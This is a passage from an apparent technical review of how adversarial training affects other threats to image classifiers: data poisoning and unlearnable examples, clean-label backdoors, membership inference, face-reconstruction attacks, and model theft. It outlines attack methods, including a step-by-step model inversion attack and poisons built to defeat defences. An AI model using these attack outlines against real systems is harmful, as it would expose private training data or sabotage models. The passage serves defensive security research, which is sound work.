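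The results were worst for purifiers, which clean an image by blurring it, compressing it or using a generative model before it reaches a classifier. Against eight purifiers, ordinary PGD on the classifier succeeded 5% to 33% of the time, while attacks designed against a ninth purifier succeeded 58% to 96% of the time. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which may explain part of this difference. It cannot explain all of it, because attacks designed through simple blurring succeeded no more than about 16% of the time against four of the five generative purifiers.

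Adversarially trained networks probably share weak points because they learn to ignore the same things. Wang and colleagues mapped the pixels to which each network was most sensitive. The maps of ordinary networks were noisy and barely overlapped, while those of robust networks overlapped and concentrated on meaningful parts of the image. A perturbation that fools one robust network has to disturb those parts, which other robust networks also depend on.

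Networks of different designs are unlikely to rely on the same parts of a picture by chance, so this similarity is mildly encouraging for the idea that adversarial training improves how networks recognise objects. But it is a drawback for security, because keeping a robust model secret protects a company less once someone publishes a model trained in a similar way, and switching at random between several robust models helps less than their number suggests.

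## Protection against tampered training data

An attacker can also target a model before it is trained, because companies collect training images from the web, where anyone can tamper with them. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared this kind of tampering, called data poisoning, more than other attacks on machine learning. Adversarial training already alters every training image, so it might also cancel an attacker's alterations, depending on what the attacker is trying to achieve.

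| Aim of the poisoning | What the attacker usually changes | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy in general | Most or all of the training images, slightly | Poor accuracy on clean test images |
| Get one chosen input mislabelled | A small number of training images | Normal accuracy |
| Plant a backdoor | A small share of images, which receive a trigger such as a patch in one corner | Normal accuracy until the trigger appears |

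In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes labels.

Data poisoning can also be defensive. Researchers develop accuracy-lowering poisons, called "unlearnable examples", for people who want to stop companies from training on their photographs. If adversarial training defeats such a poison, it helps the company rather than the owner of the photographs.

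### The worst-case-loss bound

Tao and colleagues have a short argument for why adversarial training should protect against clean-label poisons that lower accuracy. Suppose the attacker changes a clean image $x$ by a perturbation $p$ no larger than $\epsilon$, and the developer receives $x' = x + p$ with the correct label $y$. The change that leads back to the clean image is $-p$, which is the same size as $p$. So the clean image is one of the images that adversarial training considers when it searches around $x'$ with a budget of $\epsilon$, and its loss cannot exceed the worst loss in that region:

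$$L(\theta, x, y) = L(\theta, x'-p, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)$$

Averaged over all the images, the left side is the ordinary loss on the clean data, which the developer never sees, and the right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises on the poisoned data. If training makes the right side small, the left side must be small too.

The argument fails if the developer's budget is smaller than the attacker's, because the clean image may then lie outside the search region. A larger budget keeps the inequality true but makes it looser, and usually lowers clean accuracy. The argument also fails if the attacker has changed the label, since training then lowers the loss for the wrong answer.

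Even when the inequality holds, it bounds only the average loss over clean images. A network can have a very low average loss and still mislabel the one photograph an attacker cares about. A backdoored network can do well on every clean image, because none of them contains the trigger. The inequality also doesn't help if its right side stays large, and an attacker can try to keep it large by making the poisoned data hard to learn even with adversarial training.

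Within the limits of the argument, the defence works well in practice. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 data poisoned in six ways, each with perturbations limited to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy with clean training data but only 9.4% to 61.4% with poisoned data. Adversarial training with the same perturbation limit gave 82.8% to 86.7% with poisoned data, about the same as its 85.2% with clean data. Adding random noise of the same size instead hardly helped.

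One of the simplest poisons adds a faint random pattern to every image, with one pattern per class. It takes seconds to make, yet a network trained normally learned the patterns instead of the objects and reached only 10.1% accuracy, about chance. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 84.6%. In other tests, where the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5, defence budgets of about 0.1 to 0.4 worked best, so the full budget in the proof is sufficient but often larger than needed for a given poison.

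Adversarial examples can also serve as poison. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a picture of a dog, altered so that a network classifies it as a cat but still labelled "dog", teaches a new network to associate cat features with dogs. A network trained on such images fitted them almost perfectly, but did as badly on the original versions as on pictures it had never seen. This matters for data augmentation, because training only on a fixed set of adversarial examples can ruin a model. Adversarial training probably avoids the problem because its perturbations keep changing, which leaves no fixed pattern to learn.

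Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about nine points if the data turns out to be clean. However, a developer with even a small set of trusted test images can train normally first and check the model's accuracy on them. A fall from 95% to 10% would be obvious, and the developer could then switch to adversarial training or look for better data. Tao and colleagues found that adding clean images also helped.

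### Poisons built to defeat adversarial training

Attackers can tamper with training data to weaken the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that they can do this by making training images easier to classify. Suppose a faint feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and both the poisoner and a later attacker can change it by 2. On clean data, adversarial training can lower the feature from +1 to −1, so the network learns to ignore it. If the poisoner first raises the feature to +3, adversarial training can lower it only to +1, which still indicates the right class, so the network learns to rely on it. When the network is used on unpoisoned images, the feature averages +1 again, and an attacker can lower it to −1, which indicates the wrong class.

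On CIFAR-10, with all budgets at 8/255, this poison cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 47.0% to 35.4%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the model had improved. Three other datasets showed the same pattern.

Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget counters the attack. To protect every image within $\epsilon$ of the clean one, the budget has to cover the distance from the poisoned image to the clean image plus a further $\epsilon$, a total of at most $2\epsilon$. In practice, a budget of 14/255 was enough and restored robust accuracy to 48.6%, with 80.0% clean accuracy. The attack also needs control of most of the data, and it did almost no damage when 80% of the images were left clean.

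*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a poison can substantially lower a network's accuracy even when the training budget is as large as the poison's. Researchers had believed that a training budget at least that large prevented almost all of the damage. With both budgets at 8/255, the poison lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.3 points, as much as discarding 83% of the training data.

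Their method makes different classes share features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes each image away from the centre of its own class in the network's internal representation, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. This is consistent with the inequality, because the poison makes the classes overlap so much that the worst-case loss on the poisoned data stays high. That loss is the upper limit on the clean loss, so the clean loss can be high too.

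In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have since built a stronger poison, MI-UE, which makes images of the same class look nearly identical to the network. They argue that effective poisons reduce the mutual information between clean and poisoned features, so the features a network extracts from poisoned images contain less information about those of the clean images. They compared MI-UE with earlier poisons on CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures are accuracies on clean test images.

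| Poison | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, budget 4/255 | Budget 6/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Error-minimising noise, which makes images too easy to learn from | 24.2% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| SEM, an earlier poison designed to survive adversarial training | 14.8% | 29.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Entangled features (Wen and colleagues) | 92.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
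| MI-UE | 10.0% | 31.8% | 45.6% | 70.6% |

MI-UE causes a 14.5-point drop when the budgets are equal, and a 42-point drop when the developer underestimates the poison's budget by a quarter. A real developer would not know the poisoner's budget, so the second figure may be more relevant. The entangled-feature poison hardly affects ordinary training, so a developer could be worse off for having used the defence.

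*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) also reports a poison that withstands adversarial training. Adversarial training on the poisoned data reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the original data. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy even without poisoning, which probably explains part of that gap.

JPEG compression takes much less computation than adversarial training and works better against MI-UE. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the poisoned images at a quality setting of 20 and then trained normally, accuracy recovered to 85.3%, compared with 86.6% for clean images compressed in the same way. Adversarial training protects against most of these poisons, but compression is probably the better first defence to try when a developer suspects poisoning.

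### Backdoors and the trade-off

The worst-case-loss bound does not cover backdoors, and adversarial training can make them worse. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a patch in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all of which already belonged to the attacker's target class (a clean-label attack). The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They measured backdoor success as the share of patched test images that the network assigned to the target class.

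| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Weaker backdoor attacks also succeeded more often after adversarial training. With 1% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the backdoor worked 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger, it worked 31.1% and 69.8% of the time, respectively.

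Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each kind of network uses. An ordinary network can recognise the target class from faint textures, without relying much on the patch. An adversarially trained network learns to ignore such textures and depends more on strong, visible features, such as a patch that appears in only one class. The patch also lies far outside the perturbation budget used in training.

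This is plausible, but the only direct evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels affected the networks' predictions on an example from ImageNet. A NeurIPS reviewer called the analysis too preliminary for that reason. The explanation also fits some triggers better than others. Removing the blue from a few pixels is barely visible, yet this trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%. The NeurIPS meta-review suggested the narrower finding that robust networks use different features and therefore more readily pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class. That seems a better description than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

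The clean labels matter here. If the attacker relabels the patched images, an ordinary network has to learn the patch to fit the new labels. Such backdoors already succeed nearly every time, so adversarial training can hardly raise their success rate.

### Matching the training attack to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the patch experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the budget and type of perturbation used in training. With $\ell_\infty$ training, the backdoor's success rate rose with the budget, as Weng and colleagues had found, and was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was down to about 70%.

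Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of recolouring them, did much better. With a small budget, it cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.0% and kept 84.2% clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving the pixels distorts the patch, leaving no stable pattern for the network to learn.

The results were reversed for triggers spread over the whole image. One attack blends a faint picture of Hello Kitty into each poisoned photograph. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only 4/255 reduced its success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. The worst-case-loss bound cannot explain this protection, because the attacker had changed the labels and the blended picture can alter a pixel by up to about 25/255. The network probably stops relying on any pattern that small changes can partly cancel.

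The search for the worst perturbation was important. When random pixel movements reduced clean accuracy about as much as spatial training did, the patch still worked 45.0% of the time. With random noise that reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount, the Hello Kitty trigger still worked 56.9% of the time.

The two sets of results mostly agree. Where both teams tested a patch with clean labels and a moderate $\ell_\infty$ budget, both found that adversarial training strengthened the backdoor. Gao and colleagues fairly call the earlier finding "incomplete", since it does not extend to other budgets and perturbations. Weng and colleagues' result for a watermark fits less well. The watermark seems closer to a blended picture than to a patch, yet its success on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.2% to 90.9% under adversarial training. Differences between the attacks could explain this, because the watermark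 was used with clean labels and Hello Kitty with false ones, and the watermark may have been more visible.

A developer doesn't know in advance what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations with spatial ones. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the success rate fell to 5.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. A rival method that repairs the finished network with a few clean images left the average success rate on CIFAR-10 at 7.8% and clean accuracy at 88.2%. For many developers who have clean images, that would be the better choice.

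The defence has also been tested only mildly against attackers who know about it. Gao and colleagues designed an attack against $\ell_\infty$ training that succeeded less than 3% of the time. But it succeeded at most 48.7% of the time against ordinary training, so the attack itself was weak. In the published 2023 version of their paper, spatial training defended against most dirty-label patches but failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

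A newer backdoor casts doubt on the rule that the training attack should resemble the trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation, so by that rule adversarial training should work well against it. On three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under PGD but did not reduce the backdoor's success. Resemblance seems to help against some older triggers but not to be enough against a more carefully designed one.

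### Defending against both threats

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, generate poisons during training instead of the usual perturbations and teach the network to resist them. They report strong protection against various poisoning attacks and expect the approach to extend to future ones. Gao and colleagues, however, described its performance against backdoors as unsatisfactory. Even so, the approach is one of the clearer cases of small-perturbation research supplying a method for a different threat, because it keeps the min-max structure and replaces the attack.

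Adversarial training also affects how well other backdoor defences work. Weng and colleagues tested two defences that try to find poisoned images before training. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the defences detected about half of the poisoned images for the adversarially trained network. Half of the target class was poisoned, so picking images from that class at random would have done about as well.

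Neural Cleanse, a defence applied after training, worked better on adversarially trained networks. It reconstructs the likely trigger from the trained network, then retrains the network to ignore it. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network had learned from false labels and the other from correct labels, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

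Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, use adversarial examples to repair a network that already has a backdoor. They noticed that when they attacked such a network without aiming for a particular wrong label, it tended to classify the adversarial examples as the backdoor's target class. In one case it did so for more than 40% of them, while a clean network spread them almost evenly over the classes. Inside the backdoored network, these examples also resembled images with the trigger. This happens because the backdoor makes it easy to push the network towards the target class.

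The simplest version of their repair needs a small set of clean images and has three steps.

1. Make an adversarial example from each clean image, using the backdoored network.
2. Train the network further on these examples with their correct labels, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.
3. Train it again on the unaltered images to recover clean accuracy.

On ten ImageNet classes, a patch backdoor still worked 95.8% of the time after further training on clean images alone. Training with adversarial examples made from the same amount of clean data cut this to 1.7%, so nearly all of the protection came from the adversarial examples. Clean accuracy fell from 97.4% to 92.8%.

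Weng and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training strengthened patches. The difference is probably due to the training data. Weng and colleagues trained on the poisoned images throughout, and each of those images reinforced the link between the patch and the target class, whereas Niu and colleagues repair the network with images that don't contain the patch.

Their full method no longer needs data guaranteed to be clean. It starts with a sample of the poisoned training set and alternates between repairing the network and using the repaired network to find poisoned images still in the sample. Against five backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate from at least 99% to between 0.3% and 1.4%, with 92% to 94% accuracy on clean images. Results on traffic signs and the ImageNet subset were similar.

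Niu and colleagues also report that accuracy under PGD rose during the repair, and that the method can compete with dedicated defences against adversarial examples. A clean accuracy of 92% to 94% would be unusually high for a CIFAR-10 network that also resisted PGD well, since the networks above that were adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255 reached about 85%. The evidence that the method removes these five backdoors is much stronger than the evidence that one network can have both kinds of protection with so little loss of clean accuracy.

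## Effects on privacy and model theft

Some attackers want to learn something from a model without making it fail. In membership inference, they try to work out whether a given record was in the training data, which matters when membership is itself a secret. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) notes that anyone whose record helped to train a hospital's model was once a patient there. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives a commercial example, in which a company uses a competitor's model to find out which customers they share. Adversarial training can affect such attacks because it changes how closely a network fits its training data and which features it learns.

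### Guessing who was in the training data

For the simplest membership attack, the attacker needs a record, its correct label and the model's answer. The attacker guesses "member" if the answer is right and "non-member" if it is wrong. This works because models usually do better on the data they were trained on. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker is right about the members that the model classifies correctly and the non-members that it gets wrong:

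$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-a_{\text{test}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{train}}-a_{\text{test}})$$

Here $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracies on training data and on new data. If they are equal, the attack is no better than a coin toss.

The attacker can also turn each record into an adversarial example and guess that the record was in the training data if the model still classifies it correctly. Suppose a defended network has a robust accuracy of 90% on its training images and 45% on new ones. If the attacker tests equal numbers of each, the guesses are right 50 + (90 − 45)/2 = 72.5% of the time.

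Song and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. It correctly classified almost 100% of clean training images and 87% of clean test images. That gap lets an attacker guess whether an image was in the training set with an accuracy of only 56%. On adversarial images made with PGD, the network's accuracies were 96% and 47%, which raises the attacker's accuracy to 75%. Adversarial examples don't help against an ordinary network, because it misclassifies all of them whether or not it trained on the originals. Its accuracies on clean training and test images, 100% and 95%, give the attacker an accuracy of 52.5%.

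These percentages often overstate how useful the attack would be. In the 72.5% example, the attacker says "member" for 90% of members and 45% of non-members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, about 2% of the people the attacker names will be members, which is twice the rate from picking at random but would rarely support an accusation. Researchers now often report how many members an attack finds while wrongly naming only 1% of non-members, a figure that Song and colleagues' averages do not include.

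### Higher leakage from defended models

Song and colleagues used a slightly better attack, which classifies a record as a member when the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best, but a real attacker would have to estimate it, for example by training similar models on other data. They tried the attack on clean records and on adversarial versions of them, and the table gives the better result for each network.

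| Data | Attack accuracy, ordinary training | Attack accuracy, adversarial training | Increase in the attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (photographs of 38 people) | 55.9% | 68.8% | 3.2 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 2.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 3.5 times |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 55.4% | 60.1% | 1.9 times |

The attacker's advantage is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%. The paper's headline figure, an advantage 4.5 times as high, comes from a different kind of defence on the Yale faces. That defence trains the model using a guaranteed upper limit on the worst loss within the budget, instead of adversarial examples. It raised the attack's accuracy to 76.1%.

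Adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable in a small region around each training image, but this stability often does not extend to new images. Each training image therefore has more influence on the finished network than it would with ordinary training. Song and colleagues tested this six times, each time removing ten different CIFAR-10 training images, retraining the network and measuring how much its confidence on those images changed. The adversarially trained network's confidence changed more than the ordinary one's.

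This is clear evidence against the stronger version of the stepping-stone claim, because the defence protects one security goal at the expense of another.

### What changes the amount of leakage

Larger perturbation budgets made membership inference easier. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 66.5% of the time with a training budget of 2/255, 72.4% with 4/255 and 75.7% with 8/255. Mixing in clean images helped only partly. When they made up half of the training images, with adversarial images as the rest, the attack was right 67.2% of the time, still well above the 57.4% for ordinary training. Developers who use adversarial examples only as extra training data would probably also make their models somewhat more vulnerable to membership inference, even with the small budgets that suit that purpose.

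Network size matters because a network has to be large enough to fit the region around every training image. Larger networks fitted their adversarial training examples better and leaked more, while networks that could not fit them leaked very little. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack was 50.6% to 52.7% accurate against the three defences that train on a guaranteed limit, which was lower than against the ordinary network. But the defended networks also had clean accuracies of only 74% to 86%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

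Song and colleagues then added a penalty to adversarial training that makes the network's internal scores for clean and adversarial images more alike. On the Yale faces, robust accuracy on new images rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, and the membership attack's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, and the attack's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%. The defended Fashion-MNIST network leaked less than the ordinary one, though its clean accuracy was five points lower. These results show that a fairly robust network need not leak much about membership, but not that robustness improves privacy, because an ordinary network with a similar penalty might also have leaked less.

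A countermeasure that takes less computation is to make the model's confidence scores less extreme after training, which leaves its predictions unchanged. This reduced the success of the threshold attack, but it would not stop the simplest attack, which uses only whether the prediction is correct.

### Robust features and model inversion

A feature, in this context, is any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

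$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\,y f(x)\,\right] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can reverse it. A faint texture in a dog's image can be non-robust, whereas the dog's outline is robust. Ordinary training uses both kinds of feature, and adversarial training pushes the network to ignore the non-robust ones.

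This distinction matters for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs what the training data looked like. A modern attack on a face-recognition network works roughly as follows.

1. Obtain an image generator $G$, trained on public photographs of other people, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic face.
2. Choose the person $c$ to reconstruct and start from a random $z$.
3. Use gradients to adjust $z$ until the target network is confident that the generated face is person $c$, which means lowering $L(\theta, G(z), c)$.

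A model inversion attack usually produces a likeness of the person, not a copy of any one photograph. It works well if the network recognises people by visible facial features. If the network relies on patterns that nobody can see, the attacker can raise the network's confidence without getting any closer to the person's appearance. Adversarial training should therefore help the attacker by making the network rely more on visible features. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Mejia and colleagues in which inversion attacks on small images failed against ordinary networks but succeeded against adversarially trained ones.

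### Memorisation and reconstructed faces

Torp and colleagues investigated why some existing defences against inversion work. The developers of several of these defences believed that networks expose faces because they store too much information about the training images, so they tried to reduce that information. Torp and colleagues ran three experiments, mostly on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, and the results count against this explanation. They scored each attack by how often a separate network recognised the reconstructed face as the right person.

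In the first experiment, Torp and colleagues measured the statistical dependence between the training images and the networks' internal features. The defences that worked best did not reduce this dependence much. One defence meant to reduce it did not do so with its usual settings. When they changed the settings so that the defence did reduce the dependence, reconstruction became slightly easier, and its success rate rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

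The second experiment used a network trained on images with randomly shuffled names, so it could learn only by memorising. It gave the shuffled name for 99.6% of its training images and was right on 0.1% of new ones. The attack's reconstructions from this network looked much less like the real people than those from a normal network.

The third experiment deleted about 98% of the pixels in every image before training. The network still recognised 91.0% of new photographs, and the attack succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on whole images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the remaining pixels contained enough information to identify people and the image generator supplied the rest of each face.

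The shuffled-names network also shows that a model can resist one privacy attack and be vulnerable to another. By the formula for the simplest membership attack, an attacker who knew the shuffled names could identify its training images with 99.7% accuracy, yet the network was almost useless for reconstructing faces. Torp and colleagues' title is too broad, because memorisation still matters a great deal for membership inference.

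### Privacy defences and robust accuracy

Torp and colleagues suggest that the existing defences work by accident, because they push networks towards non-robust features. They studied 18 networks, some undefended and some trained with one of three defences meant to reduce stored information. They predicted each network's reconstruction rate from its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy at three very small perturbation budgets. The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. Networks that were easier to fool were harder to invert, and clean accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction.

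The most effective of the three defences fine-tunes only the later layers of a network on the private photographs. On a ResNet-152, it lowered the reconstruction rate from 88.2% to 19.0%. However, the defended network had zero robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.0005 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), compared with 89.9% for the undefended network.

The pattern did not hold for defences that work by disrupting the gradients an inversion attack needs. It also comes from a narrow range of networks. None of the 18 was adversarially trained, and all had robust accuracy at or near zero at the usual budget of 8/255, so the comparison is between fragile and extremely fragile networks. The pattern suggests that robust networks would be even easier to invert, but that extrapolation is a guess.

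### Anti-adversarial training

To test whether non-robust features cause the protection, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. Suppose the training program draws a photograph of Anna and, at random, the name of someone else in the dataset, Ben. It uses PGD to find a tiny perturbation that makes the current network answer "Ben". Adversarial training would then teach the network to answer "Anna" for the altered photograph. Anti-adversarial training teaches it to answer "Ben", so the network learns to rely on the invisible pattern. The full objective keeps the ordinary loss on clean photographs as well:

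$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y')\right], \qquad y' \ne y$$

Here $y'$ is the randomly chosen wrong label and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and randomly assigned five of them to anti-adversarial training. The average reconstruction rate was 84% for ordinary training and 6.5% for anti-adversarial training. Because the assignment was random and the two groups differed only in the extra term, this is much stronger evidence of causation than the earlier correlation.

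The method's clean accuracy was good, at 93.9% in the main version compared with 95.8% for the undefended network, but the loss of robustness was severe.

| Attack and budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Undefended accuracy | Anti-adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest of four attacks, 0.00001 | 96.0% | 11.9% |
| Strongest of four attacks, 0.0005 | 89.9% | 0% |
| Strongest of four attacks, 0.0025 | 12.2% | 0% |
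| Strongest of four attacks, 0.031 (about 8/255) | 0% | 0% |
| Attack using only the model's answers, 0.0025 | 89.4% | 10.1% |

The first two rows overstate the practical loss. The smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so an attacker who uploads files usually can't make such small changes. Against an attacker who has full access and can make larger changes, the undefended network has almost no protection either. The last row matters more because an attacker without access to the network's gradients can easily fool the other network at that budget but would struggle to fool the undefended one.

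The study also favoured the inversion attacker, who had a full copy of the network and a generator trained on high-quality faces, whereas many real attackers can only send queries. Nearly all of the experiments used face recognition, with some on dog breeds. The three inversion attacks were older than the defence, so an attack designed for anti-adversarial networks might recover more. Torp and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off extends to language models or image generators.

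### A map of side effects

Adversarial training can change several risks, including membership inference and model inversion. *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), collects published results on how defences affect risks they were not designed for. Besides effects on poisoning and unequal accuracy between classes, it lists the following effects of adversarial training.

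| Risk | Reported effect | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Easier | The network treats training data and new data more differently |
| Reconstruction of training data | Easier | The network's gradients are easier to interpret |
| Distribution inference: working out overall properties of the training data, such as the proportion of women | Easier | Robust features often match the property; very large budgets reduce the effect by lowering accuracy |
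| Model theft | Easier | Similar inputs get the same answer, so copying may take fewer queries (a conjecture) |
| False claims that someone else's model is a stolen copy | Harder | None |
| Attribute inference: working out a private fact about a person, such as race | Not yet tested | None |

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause most such side effects. They list factors connected with both, such as network size and the distance of training data from the boundary between classes. If a defence and a risk both increase with the same factor, the defence should make the risk worse.

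Predicting new side effects with this rule still takes a lot of judgement. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors on Duddu and colleagues' list. Under the rule, two of these imply that the defence makes the attack easier, and the other four imply the opposite. Duddu and colleagues correctly conclude that it makes the attack easier, because they treat one of the two, the difference between how a network responds to training data and to new data, as the most important factor. That choice is sensible, but it is easier to make when the answer is already known.

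### Attribute inference

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested the missing case of attribute inference, using a software library they built to test such side effects. They trained networks on census records and photographs of faces, then had an attacker guess each person's race and sex from the network's output. They gave the attacker half of the training data to learn from and ran each test ten times.

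On the census data, adversarial training with the largest budget, 0.1, raised the attack's accuracy from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.0% to 83.7%, which slightly supports using adversarial examples as extra data. On the photographs, the attack's accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at a budget of 0.06, but only to 67.8% at 0.1. For sex, it fell by about one point.

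Waheed and colleagues treat changes of less than five points as insignificant and conclude that there is no consistent effect. The photographs are a poor test because the "defended" network had a robust accuracy of only 33% at a budget of 0.06. An effect of one or two points on census data would matter little compared with the increases in membership inference.

### Copying a model and proving ownership

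In model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to a model and trains a copy on its outputs. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs for which the copy and the original give the same output. Torp and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Khaled and colleagues that found extraction often works better against adversarially trained models.

In tests on four datasets, Waheed and colleagues found that fidelity often rose with the training budget, so they suggest that adversarial training may make model theft easier. These tests did not include an ordinary network for comparison. A separate experiment in the same paper did, and its results support a different conclusion.

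| Data | Fidelity, ordinary network (separate experiment) | Fidelity, adversarial training, budgets 0.01 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% to 98.3% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9% to 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% to 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 78.9% to 86.8% |

The two experiments may have differed in other ways, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, on census records and CIFAR-10, the defended networks were harder to copy than the ordinary ones at most budgets and easier at none. The highest figure for faces, 99.7%, came from a network whose clean accuracy had fallen from 82.9% to 66.0%, so even an almost perfect copy would have little value. The evidence on model theft is too mixed to support a general rule.

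Adversarial training more clearly affects efforts to prove that a model was stolen. One method, fingerprinting, looks for a property that a model shares with its copies but not with independently trained models. Some fingerprints are adversarial examples that fool both the original and the copy, and these work less well if the model resists adversarial examples. Another kind, dataset inference, compares how far training data and other data lie from the boundary between classes, since a stolen copy should inherit the difference. Waheed and colleagues cite work in which dataset inference failed when adversarial training was used.

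A model's owner can also falsely accuse another developer of stealing it. Duddu and colleagues report that adversarial training can protect an honest developer against such an accusation. Adversarial training can therefore weaken the evidence for both genuine and false claims of theft.

### Whether the conflict is inherent

Song and colleagues leave this question open. For membership inference, most of the evidence points to overfitting. The attack depends on a gap between how the network behaves on training data and on new data, and nothing in the definition of robustness requires such a gap. The simplest attack would not work against a network that was equally robust on both. The penalty that narrowed the gap also reduced leakage, and nearly eliminated it on Fashion-MNIST. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof by Hayes that more training data also reduces the problem.

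The counterargument is that no method has closed the gap without a drawback. All six defences that Song and colleagues tested made membership inference easier on at least one dataset, as did a seventh, which uses ideas from differential privacy to add noise inside the network. Even with the penalty, the robust network for Yale faces had a gap of 11 points, and the attacker's advantage was 2.3 times that for the ordinary network. Song and colleagues add that the small-perturbation budget may be part of the problem, since it poorly describes which images should get the same label.

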